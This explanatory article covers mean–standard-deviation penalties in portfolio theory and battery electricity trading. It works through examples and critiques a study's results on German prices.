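# Penalising forecast standard deviation in sequential decisions under uncertainty

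## Acting on an uncertain forecast

Penalising forecast standard deviation is a way to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. For each action, the decision-maker estimates the expected profit and the typical size of the error in that estimate, subtracts a multiple of the error from the profit, and picks the action with the highest remainder. Electricity traders and fund managers use versions of this method, which comes from the portfolio theory of the 1950s. The usual alternative is to maximise expected profit and ignore the error. Both methods are easy to state for a single decision, but most decisions come in series. What a trader buys today limits what they can sell tomorrow, and tomorrow's forecast will differ from today's.

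### What a forecast contains

A point forecast is a single number, such as a price of €70 for noon tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every value the price might take. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) defines it as a full probability distribution given the information available when the forecast is made, so the same price can have one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) survey the methods in *Beyond Point Forecasts* and point out that many decisions depend on the uncertainty around a prediction as well as the prediction itself. Tankov and Tinsi (2021) describe a wind-power producer who pays heavy penalties for delivering too little in *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts*. When the forecast becomes less certain, that producer may need to buy energy as cover, even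 though the predicted average output has not changed.

Suppose the noon price will be either €60 or €80, with equal chances. The forecast mean is the probability-weighted average, here €70. Both outcomes lie €10 from the mean, so the forecast standard deviation, written σ, is €10. In general, σ is the square root of the variance, which is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances from the mean. Here the variance is 100 squared euros. The variances of independent errors add up, so a hundred independent errors, each with a σ of €10, have a total variance of 10,000 and a total σ of €100. Adding the standard deviations would wrongly give €1,000.

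Most forecasts allow a continuous range of prices. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of outcomes fall within one σ of the mean and, according to Besher and colleagues, roughly 86% fall within one and a half. Without that assumption, very different distributions can have the same mean and σ. For example, a price with a 90% chance of €80 and a 10% chance of €180 has a mean of €90 and a σ of €30, as does a price with a 90% chance of €100 and a 10% chance of zero.

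Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the prices in two hours each have a σ of €10 and a correlation of 0.8, and the earlier price comes in €10 above its forecast, a sensible forecaster raises the forecast for the later hour by €8. With zero correlation, the forecaster would leave it unchanged. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), who work with German prices, note in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that electricity prices in different hours tend to move together.

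The σ in a forecast is itself an estimate and can be wrong. A forecast is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur, so that a 90% range for the price contains the actual price nine times in ten. Forecasters also want sharpness, meaning a narrow range, because a calibrated range can still be too wide to be useful. The simplest way to get a σ is to measure the spread of past errors and use it for every new forecast. Besher and colleagues warn that this assumes the spread never changes, and that the resulting ranges can be badly off for forecasts several steps ahead. Weather centres run their models many times from slightly different starting points and estimate uncertainty from the spread of the results, which is often too small according to Tankov and Tinsi.

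### Decisions in sequence

Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, describes a wide range of problems as an alternating sequence of decisions and new information. His general model consists of a state, a decision, new information, a rule that turns these into the next state, and an objective. Suppose a shop with 20 items in stock orders 10 more. If customers then ask for 25, the shop starts the next day with 5. If they ask for 40, it starts with none, and it can no longer place the order that would have been right. The state is stock for the shop, cash and holdings for a fund, and stored energy for a battery. It also includes what the decision-maker knows. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) includes in the state everything needed to work out the rewards, the constraints and the next state, so current forecasts belong there if the decision depends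 on them.

News that arrives between decisions changes the forecast. In Tankov and Tinsi's models, the expected revision of the mean is zero, because a forecaster who expects to raise the forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The variance shrinks on average as the target date approaches, but not steadily. In their forecasts for a French wind plant, the uncertainty band sometimes widens.

How much a decision-maker can use new information depends on the form of the plan. A fixed schedule lists every action in advance, while a policy gives an action for every situation that may arise. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives an example in which a short road leads to two passages, one of them blocked, and the traveller cannot see which until they arrive. A longer road is safe. Suppose the safe road takes 30 minutes, the short road takes 10 through the open passage or 60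 through the blocked one, and each passage is equally likely to be blocked. Choosing the short road and a passage in advance takes 35 minutes on average, so the best schedule is the safe road. The policy "short road, then whichever passage is open" always takes 10 minutes.

Re-planning is a common compromise. At each step, the decision-maker plans a whole schedule from the current state, carries out only the first action, and then plans again with new information. Engineers call this model predictive control, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) ranks it among the most influential methods in modern control. It usually does far better than a fixed schedule because it corrects itself along the way, but it can still fall short of the best policy. The traveller who re-plans compares 35 minutes with 30 at the outset, takes the safe road, and never reaches the point where re-planning would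 have helped. The general reason, according to *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025), is that each plan leaves out the planner's ability to react later.

One remedy is to plan the reactions in advance. The planner draws a scenario tree of possible price paths and chooses an action at every fork. If two paths are identical up to some point, the action at that point must be the same for both, because the planner cannot yet tell them apart. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this rule non-anticipativity. Trees grow quickly with the number of steps, which is one reason re-planning remains popular.

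The gain from acting on forecast updates can be modest. In Tankov and Tinsi's simulated wind trading, a producer who tracked changes in both the mean and the uncertainty of the forecast earned 5% more than one who used point forecasts alone.

### A battery with two hours to sell in

Consider an empty battery that can hold 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. Its operator can fill it in the morning at a forecast price of €40, with a standard deviation (σ) of €10, and then sell at one of two times.

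| Action | Forecast price per MWh | σ | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in the morning | €40 | €10 | |
| Sell at noon | €70 | €10 | €30 |
| Sell in the evening | €90 | €30 | €50 |

The model here assumes that the battery loses no energy between purchase and sale, although real batteries lose some. Hirsch and Ziel assume a 5% loss when charging and another 5% when discharging. The model also assumes that the operator is a price taker, whose trade is too small to move the market. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2026) makes the same assumption in a much more detailed model.

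A risk-neutral operator cares only about expected profit, so it buys in the morning and sells in the evening, earning €50 on average. The σ of €30 does not affect its choice.

That is a schedule, whereas a risk-neutral policy would wait for the noon price and sell at once if it exceeded the current evening forecast. The policy's value depends on what the operator learns by noon. Suppose the prices are independent and normally distributed. If nothing has changed the evening forecast of €90, the noon price exceeds it on about one day in 44, and the option to switch is worth less than ten cents a day. If the operator instead knows the evening price exactly by noon, noon is the better hour on about 26% of days, and switching on those days raises the average selling price from €90 to about €95 and the expected profit to about €55.

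An operator who knew every price from the start would earn the same €55. This perfect-foresight profit is the standard benchmark for battery trading. Das and Schlüter (2025), in *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support*, compute it by solving the battery's scheduling problem a second time with the prices that actually occurred. They then value the forecast-based schedule at those same prices, and it can never earn more. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this profit an unattainable upper bound. *Risk aware battery arbitrage* (2026) describes a proposed contract that pays operators according to how close they come to the foresight profit.

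The cost of a penalty should be measured from the profit the same forecast would earn without one, which is €50 in the example. Das and Schlüter suggest that the gap between a cautious strategy and perfect foresight shows the profit sacrificed to caution, but part of that gap comes from not knowing the future. In the example, even the risk-neutral schedule earns €5 less than perfect foresight, because nobody knows in the morning what will happen in the evening.

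### Two objectives

The risk-neutral objective is to make the expected profit as large as possible. The penalised objective is to maximise

expected profit − λ × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the profit and the penalty weight λ is the number of euros of expected profit that the decision-maker will give up to remove one euro of standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, an extra €10 of standard deviation counts as heavily as a loss of €5 in expected profit. With λ = 0 the decision-maker is risk-neutral again.

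There is a good argument for leaving λ at zero when the same small decision comes up every day. In the battery example, the evening price beats the noon price by €20 on average. If the prices are independent, the variance of the difference is 100 + 900 = 1,000, so its σ is about €32 and noon may well win on any one day. Over 100 independent days, the evening seller's average lead grows to €2,000 while its σ grows only to about €316, so the noon seller practically never comes out ahead. This argument is weaker when the days are not independent. A forecaster who misjudges a cold spell or the price of gas will make errors in the same direction for weeks, and the evening seller's average advantage will then take much longer to show.

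Debt is another reason to care about the spread. An operator with a loan needs enough cash on the day each instalment falls due, and a run of poor evenings can leave it unable to pay even if later evenings would have made up the shortfall.

Many firms also limit how much a trader may lose. Suppose the operator has paid €40 in the morning and both selling prices are normally distributed. The evening sale then loses money about one time in 20, and the noon sale about one time in 740. Penalising σ is an indirect way to stay within such a limit, but some battery models account for losses directly. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, for example, weighs expected revenue against the average result in the worst cases.

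Another reason to penalise a forecast's standard deviation, σ, is distrust of the forecast. Das and Schlüter penalise every unit a battery buys or sells in proportion to σ, so that it trades less in hours when the price predictions are less reliable. How well this works depends on how well σ is calibrated. An overconfident forecaster reports too small a σ, which makes the penalty too small in the hours when it should reduce trading.

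Penalising standard deviation changes the kind of problem the decision-maker has to solve. A week's expected profit is the sum of its days' expected profits, however the days are related, so a risk-neutral operator can compare plans by adding up averages. Standard deviations do not generally add up this way. *Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017) sets out a general model for virtually any sequential decision under uncertainty, provided the objective uses "expectations instead of risk measures".

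## Subtracting standard deviation from expected profit in a single decision

The portfolio theory behind the penalised objective had a forerunner in 1935, when the economist J. R. Hicks suggested that an investor could describe an uncertain return by its mean and some measure of its spread. Hicks did not say which measure to use and, as Sullivan (2011) notes in *A.D. Roy*, took the idea no further. According to *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013), the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti published the first formal mean-variance model in 1940, but it was in Italian and had little influence at the time. Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy published the two papers that founded the field in 1952. Both papers cover a single period, in which the investor chooses once and waits for the result.

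### Markowitz and the efficient set

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began by rejecting the rule that investors should maximise expected return. Under that rule, a mixture of securities is never better than putting everything into the one with the highest expected return. Investors do diversify, and Markowitz thought this sensible, so he rejected the rule both as a description of their behaviour and as advice. He also considered the reply that an investor could spread money over many securities with equally high expected returns, so that unexpectedly high and low returns cancel out. He argued that returns move together too much for this to work. Sixty railway shares, for example, are likely to do badly at the same time.

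His alternative treats expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio has a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. The battery operator can use the same test. Suppose the morning price is certain to be €40, the errors in the noon and evening prices are independent, and the operator can sell part of the 1 MWh at each time.

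| Share sold in the evening | Expected profit | σ of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €30 | €10.00 |
| 10% | €32 | €9.49 |
| 20% | €34 | €10.00 |
| 50% | €40 | €15.81 |
| 100% | €50 | €30.00 |

Selling everything at noon is not efficient. If the operator moves 20% of the energy to the evening, expected profit rises by €4 and σ stays at €10 because the two errors partly offset each other. The efficient choices are to sell between 10% and 100% of the energy in the evening. Below 10%, moving more energy to the evening raises expected profit and lowers σ.

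Markowitz proposed that investors look at the efficient combinations of expected return and variance and choose the one they want, without subtracting anything from the expected return. In *Harry M. Markowitz*, an account of his own career, he recalled that with two criteria it seemed natural to assume that investors choose from this set. He also pointed out in 1952 that an investor who cares about standard deviation instead of variance will still choose from it, since a portfolio with less variance always has a smaller standard deviation. A penalty weight picks one member of the efficient set. The insurance economist Karl Borch objected in 1969 that ranking investments by mean and variance was logically absurd.

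### Roy's disaster level and Baumol's floor

A *Comment* (1974) on the safety-first principle notes that Markowitz and Roy both explain diversification but have very different objectives, and that Roy's is to minimise the probability of disaster. The investor names a disastrous result and chooses the action that makes it least likely. If profits follow a normal distribution, this is the action whose expected profit is the most standard deviations above the disaster level.

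Suppose the battery operator must sell everything at one time and regards any loss as a disaster. Expected profit is 30/10 = 3 standard deviations above zero for a noon sale and 50/30 = 1.67 for an evening sale, so Roy's rule chooses noon. Now suppose the operator must pay a €25 loan instalment from the day's profit. Expected profit is only 0.5 standard deviations above that level for the noon sale and 0.83 for the evening sale. The evening sale is now safer, although its σ is three times as large.

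William Baumol made this point the basis of a new criterion. An investment with a high σ can be relatively safe, Baumol (1963) argued in *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection*, if its expected value E is high enough. What matters is the floor

E − Kσ,

where K is a constant. Roy fixes the floor and looks for the largest number of standard deviations above it, while Baumol fixes the number of standard deviations and looks at how high the floor is. K also has a reading as a probability, since a larger K gives a floor that the result is less likely to break.

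With K = 2, the battery operator's floor is €13.03 when 10% of the energy goes to the evening and €14.00 when 20% does. It then falls to €8.38 at 50% and −€10 at 100%. Markowitz's test keeps the 10% split because it has the smallest σ. Baumol's test removes it because the 20% split has a higher expected profit and a higher floor. Only the splits from 20% upwards remain, which is what Baumol meant by a smaller efficient set.

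The operator must still decide between a higher floor and a higher expected profit. Maximising expected profit − λσ always chooses the highest floor, with λ in place of K. In finance, this is called minimising value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small stated probability. Alexander and Baptista (2002), in *Economic implications of using a mean-VaR model for portfolio selection*, showed that some risk-averse investors would choose portfolios with a larger standard deviation if they switched from variance to value-at-risk. The battery is an example of how this can happen, since the 20% split has both a larger σ and a higher floor than the 10% split.

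Three years after Baumol's article, the same journal published a short objection. According to *A Comment on Baumol (E, L) Efficient Portfolios* (1966), the criterion is useful only to investors who reject portfolios that contain riskless assets. A little algebra shows why a riskless asset makes such a difference. An investor who can hold any mixture of cash and one risky portfolio gains a constant amount of expected profit, say h, for each extra unit of σ. The floor then changes by h − K per unit of σ:

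- If h is less than K, the floor falls all the way as the risky holding grows. Every larger holding has a higher expected profit and a lower floor, so Baumol's test removes nothing.
- If h is greater than K, expected profit and the floor rise together, and the test removes everything except the largest holding the investor can afford.

The argument depends on the constant rate h. *The Determination of Optimal Investment Policy* shows that efficient portfolios lie on a straight line only if a riskless asset exists and everyone can borrow and lend at a single interest rate. If an investor pays more to borrow than they earn on savings, the line bends, and Baumol's test can again rule out some choices.

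### How much to trade

The same straight line appears whenever a trader can choose the size of a position. Take a trade with an expected profit m of €50 per MWh and a standard deviation s of €25 per MWh, and let x be the number of MWh. All the energy sells at the same price, so the error is the same for each MWh. The expected profit is x·m and the standard deviation is x·s. With a penalty on standard deviation, the objective is

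x·m − λ·x·s = x·(m − λs).

This is a straight line in x. If m/s is greater than λ, each extra MWh adds the same positive amount, so the trader should trade up to the limit. If m/s is less than λ, the trader should not trade at all. Here m/s is 2, so a trader with λ = 1.5 trades as much as possible and one with λ = 2.5 trades nothing.

A penalty on half the variance gives a different objective:

x·m − (γ/2)·x²·s².

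A small increase in x still adds m per MWh to expected profit, but it adds γ·x·s² per MWh to the penalty, and that amount grows with x. The best position is the one at which the two are equal, which is

x* = m/(γs²).

With γ = 0.02, the best position is 50/(0.02 × 625) = 4 MWh. The table compares the three traders when the limit is 8 MWh.

| Position | Expected profit | σ of profit | Expected profit − 1.5σ | Expected profit − 2.5σ | Expected profit − 0.01 × variance |
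|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MWh | €0 | €0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 MWh | €100 | €50 | 25 | −25 | 75 |
| 4 MWh | €200 | €100 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| 6 MWh | €300 | €150 | 75 | −75 | 75 |
| 8 MWh | €400 | €200 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule is very sensitive near its threshold. If λ is 2 and the forecaster lowers m from €50.50 to €49.50, the best position drops from 8 MWh to zero, whereas under the variance penalty it drops only from 4.04 MWh to 3.96. Nearly every trader's forecasts contain errors of a euro or two, which is a practical argument for penalising variance when the main decision is how much to trade.

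The all-or-nothing result also appears in Tobin's (1958) *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, which examines why people hold cash when bonds pay interest. Tobin first considered an investor who is certain what the interest rate will be in a year, and who can hold cash or bonds that pay a fixed income for ever. If that investor expects a rate of 5%, bonds are the better choice at any current rate above about 4.76%, because the interest outweighs any expected fall in the bonds' price. Below that rate cash is better. The investor therefore holds only one of the two. Tobin then made the investor uncertain about the future rate, so that risk and expected return both grow in proportion to the share held in bonds. With a constant penalty per unit of σ, this investor still chooses all bonds or all cash, because the return and the penalty grow at constant rates. For the investor to hold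 both, the penalty for an extra unit of σ has to increase as σ grows, as it does when the investor penalises variance.

### When the trader already carries risk

The all-or-nothing result holds only if the trade is the trader's sole source of risk. Suppose the trader's firm also has an uncertain profit from other business, independent of the trade, with standard deviation B. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the total profit is √(B² + x²s²). If B is €150 and s is €25 per MWh, the first MWh raises the total standard deviation by only about €2.07, to €152.07, compared with €25 if the trade were the only risk.

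As the position grows, each further MWh adds more to the total, and the best position is again the one at which the extra penalty equals m. Writing h for m/s, the solution is

x·s = hB/√(λ² − h²), provided that h is less than λ.

With h = 2, λ = 2.5 and B = €150, the right-hand side is 300/1.5 = €200, so the trader should take 8 MWh. If B were zero, the trader would take nothing. If h is at least λ, there is no best size and the trader goes to the limit, as before.

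Oddly, the formula makes the position proportional to B, so a firm whose other business becomes twice as risky should double its trade if it has the capacity. Under a variance penalty, B² is a constant that the trade cannot change, so the best position stays at 4 MWh. It also matters which profit the operator penalises, because an operator who applies λ = 2.5 to each trade separately will reject one that the firm should accept when it applies the same weight to its total profit.

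Existing risk reduces the penalty on a new trade by less when their errors are positively correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the first MWh adds about ρ·s to the total standard deviation. With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 2.5, the penalty on that MWh is about €56, more than the €50 it earns, so the trader should again stay out.

Fund managers face the same problem when they must invest all their money in risky assets. They cannot take less risk than the safest portfolio of those assets, so its σ takes the place of B. Durand, Gould and Maller, in *On the Performance of the Minimum VaR Portfolio*, give a formula of the same form for the portfolio with the highest floor. They allow investors to sell securities they do not own, so positions can grow without limit. A highest floor then exists only if K is greater than the rate at which expected return rises with σ for very large positions. Otherwise, the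 investor can always raise the floor by taking more risk, although it may only approach a limit.

That problem did not arise in their data, which covered US shares from 1926 to 2007 and international exchange-traded funds. They set K so that returns should fall below the floor 1%, 5% or 10% of the time. With these penalties, the portfolios with the highest floor were generally towards the low-risk end of the efficient set, but were clearly different from the one with the smallest variance.

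### Units and the size of the stakes

The weight on standard deviation, λ, is a pure number because expected profit and standard deviation are both in euros. A trader who switches to counting in cents can therefore keep the same λ. The weight on variance, γ, is measured per euro because variance is in squared euros, so a γ of 0.02 becomes 0.0002 when the trader counts in cents. A trader who leaves it at 0.02 will trade a hundredth of the intended amount.

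Suppose the battery operator must sell everything at one time, either at noon or in the evening. With λ = 0.5, the noon sale scores 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 25 and the evening sale scores 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35. If the battery holds 2 MWh instead of 1, both scores double, to 50 and 70, and the evening sale still scores higher.

With a variance weight of γ = 0.04, the noon sale scores 30 − 2 = 28 and the evening sale scores 50 − 18 = 32, so the operator again prefers the evening. Doubling the battery doubles each expected profit and multiplies each variance by four. The noon score becomes 60 − 8 = 52 and the evening score becomes 100 − 72 = 28, so the operator switches to noon.

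The better behaviour depends on the operator. A firm that could easily absorb a €30 loss may reasonably become more careful when the possible loss is €30,000, and a fixed γ makes it do so. A fixed λ suits an operator whose capital grows in line with its trades, and it lets firms of different sizes use the same number. The Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation, is also unaffected by scale, because doubling a position doubles both quantities.

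### The weight as a slope

Plotting every possible choice, with the standard deviation of profit on the horizontal axis and expected profit on the vertical axis, makes it easier to see which one a given weight selects. The frontier is the upper left edge of these points, where no other choice has both a higher expected profit and a lower standard deviation. For the operator who can split sales between noon and evening, the frontier starts at a standard deviation of €9.49 and an expected profit of €32. It climbs steeply, then bends to the right, and ends at a standard deviation of €30 and an expected profit of €50.

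All choices with the same penalised score lie on a straight line with slope λ. The operator's best choice is the point where the highest such line touches the frontier, and the frontier's slope there is λ. This slope is the expected profit, in euros, gained by accepting the next euro of standard deviation. At the 20% split it is 2, so an operator with λ = 2 sells 20% in the evening. An operator with λ = 1 sells about 34%. At the 100% end the slope is still two thirds, so an operator with any λ up to that value sells everything in the evening.

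The curved frontier also gives the conversion between the two weights. An extra euro of σ adds γ × σ to the penalty on half the variance, so the two penalties select the same point if

λ = γ × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the total profit at that point. The operator who sells 20% in the evening has a σ of €10 and could use either λ = 2 or γ = 0.2. Elsewhere on the frontier the two weights part company. At the 34% split σ is €12.25, so γ = 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 2.45 there, and the operator with that γ would move back to the 20% split.

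For the trade of variable size, the conversion gives a matching λ, but the standard-deviation penalty with that weight does not single out one position. The best position under the variance penalty was 4 MWh, with a σ of €100, so the implied λ is 0.02 × 100 = 2. This equals m/s, the slope of the trader's straight-line frontier, so every position from zero to 8 MWh has a score of zero under the standard-deviation penalty.

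A wider set of options can change the frontier. *A Revised Geometry of Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios* (Ehrbar, 1993) objected to the usual practice of comparing only portfolios that cost the same, because for some of them a cheaper portfolio has an equal or better mean and σ. In the battery example, the 10% split of a full MWh gives an expected profit of €32 with the smallest possible σ for a full battery, €9.49. An operator who stores only 0.983 MWh and sells 15.6% of it in the evening has the same σ and expects about €32.56. If the operator may leave some capacity empty, the frontier starts as a straight line from zero with a slope of about 3.4 and joins the old curve at the 15.6% split. An operator with a λ above about 3.4 should leave the battery empty, and one with a lower λ should fill it.

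### Efficient choices that no weight selects

Some efficient choices can fail to be optimal under any fixed weight. Suppose the operator must sell the whole MWh at one time, perhaps because the market does not accept smaller offers, and can also sell in the afternoon for an expected profit of €39 with a σ of €20. The afternoon sale is on the frontier, since it has a higher expected profit than noon and a lower σ than the evening. It scores higher than noon only if λ is below 0.9, because it adds €9 of expected profit and €10 of σ. It scores higher than the evening only if λ is above 1.1, because it reduces expected profit by €11 and σ by €10, so no λ makes it the best choice. On the graph, the afternoon point lies just under the straight line from noon to evening, which is at €40 when σ is €20.

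A variance penalty can select the afternoon sale. With γ = 0.05, noon and evening both score 27.5 and the afternoon scores 39 − 10 = 29. This is possible because the afternoon point lies above the line between the other two when expected profit is plotted against σ² instead of σ. If the afternoon's expected profit were €37, the sale would still be on the frontier, but no value of γ would select it.

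An operator who wants access to every point on the frontier can limit risk instead of penalising it. Maximising expected profit with σ no higher than €20 selects the afternoon sale in both cases. The choice between standard deviation and variance then makes no difference, because a σ of at most €20 is the same condition as a variance of at most 400. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019) makes the corresponding point for a fund that must reach a given expected return with as little risk as possible: minimising standard deviation and minimising half the variance lead to the same portfolio. The drawback is that a limit does not specify how much extra expected profit would justify extra risk, so an operator with a limit of €20 will reject a sale with a σ of €21, however much more it is expected to earn.

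## A penalty on every hour of a battery schedule

A battery operator planning a whole day decides how much to buy or sell in each of 24 hours, and each hour's price has its own forecast and standard deviation, σ. In the single-decision examples, the penalty applied to the σ of the total profit. Das and Schlüter instead penalise each hour's trades separately and add up the penalties, regardless of how the hours' forecast errors are correlated.

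### The schedule as a linear programme

Their model is a linear programme, which means that the objective and the limits are all sums of the unknown quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of unknowns. Let b be the energy bought in an hour, q the energy sold, p the forecast price and η the share of energy that survives charging or discharging. The operator chooses b and q for every hour to maximise the day's total of

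η·p·q − p·b/η − λ₁·σ·q − λ₂·σ·b.

The first two terms are forecast revenue and forecast cost. The other two are the penalties, with one weight for sales and another for purchases. Each hour the stored energy rises by η·b and falls by q/η. It must stay between zero and the battery's capacity, and end the day at or above a set minimum. The battery's charging and discharging rates are also limited.

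This version of the model counts the battery's losses twice. When a battery buys 1 kWh and stores 0.95 kWh, the operator has already paid for the loss, but the objective also divides the cost by 0.95. It double-counts the loss on sales too. With η at 95%, a trade in the model breaks even only if the selling price is about 23% above the buying price, whereas a real battery would need 11%. The error affects every strategy Das and Schlüter compare, including their perfect-foresight benchmark, and makes the profits in euros too low.

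The hourly σs are fixed numbers when the operator solves the problem, so the penalty keeps the programme linear, whereas a penalty on the spread of the whole day's profit would make it nonlinear. Hirsch and Ziel point out that their mixed-integer linear programme, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, cannot handle a variance penalty and can directly optimise only the expected profit and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst few per cent of cases.

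### A fee that changes from hour to hour

Suppose for now that the battery loses no energy and that both weights equal λ. Selling 1 MWh then scores the forecast price minus λσ, and buying 1 MWh costs the forecast price plus λσ. Buying in one hour and selling in another is worthwhile only if

selling price − buying price > λ × (σ when buying + σ when selling).

The operator would choose the same schedule if a broker charged λσ for each MWh bought or sold. With λ = 0.5, a forecast of €70 and a σ of €10, it acts as if it could buy at €75 and sell at €65. Traders in real markets face a similar gap, the bid-ask spread, which *Optimal Operation and Valuation of Electricity Storages in Intraday Markets* (Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues, 2025) includes in its model of intraday battery trading. Traders pay the spread, but the penalty only affects which trades the operator makes, and those trades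 still settle at the market price.

The fee can move trades from one hour to another only if σ differs between hours. If the forecaster uses the same σ of €10 all day, the operator faces a flat fee of 20λ per MWh bought and sold. Some trades will no longer be worth making, but the fee gives the operator no reason to prefer one hour to another. The penalty can therefore steer the battery towards predictable hours only if the forecaster can tell which hours those are.

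### Evening, noon or nothing

In the running example, the forecast price is €40 in the morning, €70 at noon and €90 in the evening, with standard deviations (σ) of €10, €10 and €30. The single-decision examples treated the morning price as certain. Here it is uncertain, so the penalty applies to the purchase as well as the sale. Buying in the morning and selling at noon scores 30 − 20λ, while selling in the evening instead scores 50 − 40λ.

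| λ | Noon score | Evening score | Best choice | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | Evening | €50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | Evening | €50 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 14 | Evening | €50 |
| 1.1 | 8 | 6 | Noon | €30 |
| 1.4 | 2 | −6 | Noon | €30 |
| 1.6 | −2 | −14 | Stay idle | €0 |

The battery sells in the evening if λ is below 1, sells at noon if λ is between 1 and 1.5, and stays idle if λ is higher. Raising λ past 1 therefore moves the sale to a better-predicted hour. Such hours are often earlier ones, because forecasts are usually more accurate for the near future. With separate weights, only λ₁ matters for the choice between evening and noon, since both sales start with the same purchase. λ₂ affects whether the battery trades at all.

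The battery also trades less as λ rises. Each pair of hours has a break-even weight, equal to the price gap divided by the sum of the two σs. The weight is 30/20 = 1.5 for morning and noon, and 50/40 = 1.25 for morning and evening. On a day with several price peaks, the pairs with the lowest break-even weights drop out first as λ rises. The evening sale drops out before λ reaches its break-even weight because it competes with the noon sale for the same stored energy.

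Between these thresholds, changing λ has no effect. An operator who tries 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gets the same schedule each time, but a change from 0.99 to 1.01 reduces expected profit from €50 to €30. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), a theoretical study of battery trading, explains that if the objective is linear in the schedule, one of the best schedules is always at a corner of the feasible set. Here the corners are a full evening sale, a full noon sale and an empty battery. Each corner remains the best choice over a range of penalised prices, and the schedule jumps when prices leave that range. Averaged over a year, profit falls more smoothly as λ rises, because different days have different thresholds.

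The thresholds are also sensitive to how the model treats energy losses. The next table gives them for a battery that stores 1 MWh.

| Energy losses | Sell in the evening | Sell at noon | Stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | λ below 1 | λ from 1 to 1.5 | λ above 1.5 |
| 5% each way, counted once | λ below 1 | λ from 1 to 1.22 | λ above 1.22 |
| 5% each way, counted twice | λ below 0.95 | Never | λ above 0.95 |

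With the double counting in Das and Schlüter's formula, the operator in this example never chooses the safer noon sale and instead switches directly from the riskiest trade to not trading.

### What the penalty cost on German prices

Das and Schlüter tested the method on German electricity prices for 2021, 2022 and 2023, with a 10 kWh battery that can charge or discharge at most 5 kWh per hour. They used three forecasting models and, for each forecast day, trained their own model on the previous four years of data. Their model sorts past days into market regimes, such as calm periods and price spikes, and trains a separate neural network for each regime. It then averages the networks' forecasts, weighted by how likely each regime is. If two equally likely regimes give forecasts of €60 and €80, each with a σ of €10, the combined forecast is €70 with a σ of about €14, because the combined σ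 includes the uncertainty about which regime will apply.

The other two models are a deep neural network and a linear regression that drops the least useful inputs. For each model, Das and Schlüter computed schedules with and without the penalty. The table gives the mean profits at the actual prices, apparently in euros per day. A 10 kWh battery earns €1 before losses when it fully charges and then sells the energy for €100 per MWh more than it paid.

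| Forecasting model | Penalty | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Schlüter's own | No | 0.4459 | 1.0792 | 0.6160 |
| Das and Schlüter's own | Yes | 0.2712 | 0.7203 | 0.1150 |
| Deep neural network | No | 0.4616 | 1.0867 | 0.6227 |
| Deep neural network | Yes | 0.2307 | 0.5834 | 0.0210 |
| Linear regression | No | 0.4654 | 1.1250 | 0.6267 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.2720 | 0.8001 | 0.1254 |
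| Perfect foresight | – | 0.5345 | 1.2712 | 0.6995 |

With Das and Schlüter's model, the penalty reduced mean profit by 39% in 2021, 33% in 2022 and 81% in 2023. The reductions were 42%, 29% and 80% with the regression, and 50%, 46% and 97% with the neural network. Most of the gap to perfect foresight came from the penalty. In 2023, their model earned about 0.58 less than perfect foresight with the penalty and 0.08 less without it.

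The price-gap rule probably explains why the losses were much larger in 2023 than in 2022. The forecast intervals from Das and Schlüter's model had almost the same average width in both years, about €52 per MWh, so the penalty was probably similar. The price gaps were much larger in 2022, when a schedule with perfect foresight earned nearly twice as much as in 2023. A penalty smaller than a trade's price gap in 2022 would often have been larger than the whole gap in 2023.

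The 2025 paper gives no values for λ₁ or λ₂. This makes the losses hard to interpret, since a large enough weight would reduce any strategy's profit to zero. The paper also does not explain where the σs for the neural network and the regression came from. Das and Schlüter write that neither model has a built-in way to estimate uncertainty, but both need a σ for every hour in the penalised schedules. Without the penalty, the three models' profits were within about 4% of each other. With it, the neural network earned much less than the other two, possibly because its σs were larger, badly matched to the hours, or both.

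Das and Schlüter also planned to compare the strategies' exposure to risk and to show how the trade-off changes with λ. They report mean profits, the distance of these from perfect foresight, and plots of daily profit, but no standard deviation of profit, worst-day figure or other measure of realised risk. The table therefore shows how much profit is lost through caution, but not how much risk is avoided.

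The penalty is useful only if it reduces risk by more than using less of the battery would for the same loss of profit. Scaling the whole schedule down by 39% would reduce both profit and its standard deviation by 39%. In the running example, the penalty does better than scaling down if the price errors are independent. Moving the sale from evening to noon then reduces expected profit by 40% and its standard deviation by 55%, from about €32 to €14. Mean profits alone cannot show whether the same happened on German prices. A later version, which Das and Schlüter published with Lorenz Schneider in *Energy Economics* in 2026, adds French and Norwegian prices.

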